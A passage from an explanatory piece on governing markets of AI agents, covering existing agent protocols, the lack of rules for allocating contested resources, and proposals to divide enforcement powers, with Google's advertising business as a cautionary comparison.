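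Bansal and colleagues list existing protocols from Google, Anthropic and others that let agents use tools, exchange messages and make payments. Aldridge argues that these protocols still lack an allocation layer, meaning rules that decide who gets a resource when several agents want it. Without such rules, the resource may go to whichever agent is fastest or haggles best, as in the simulations and trials above.

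These markets also need someone to enforce their rules. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli recommends dividing powers among different institutions, and asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents could reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm. Google's advertising business shows why dividing powers matters. Google ran the exchange, bid for many of the buyers and supplied software to the sellers, and outsiders learned many of the details only when governments took it to court.
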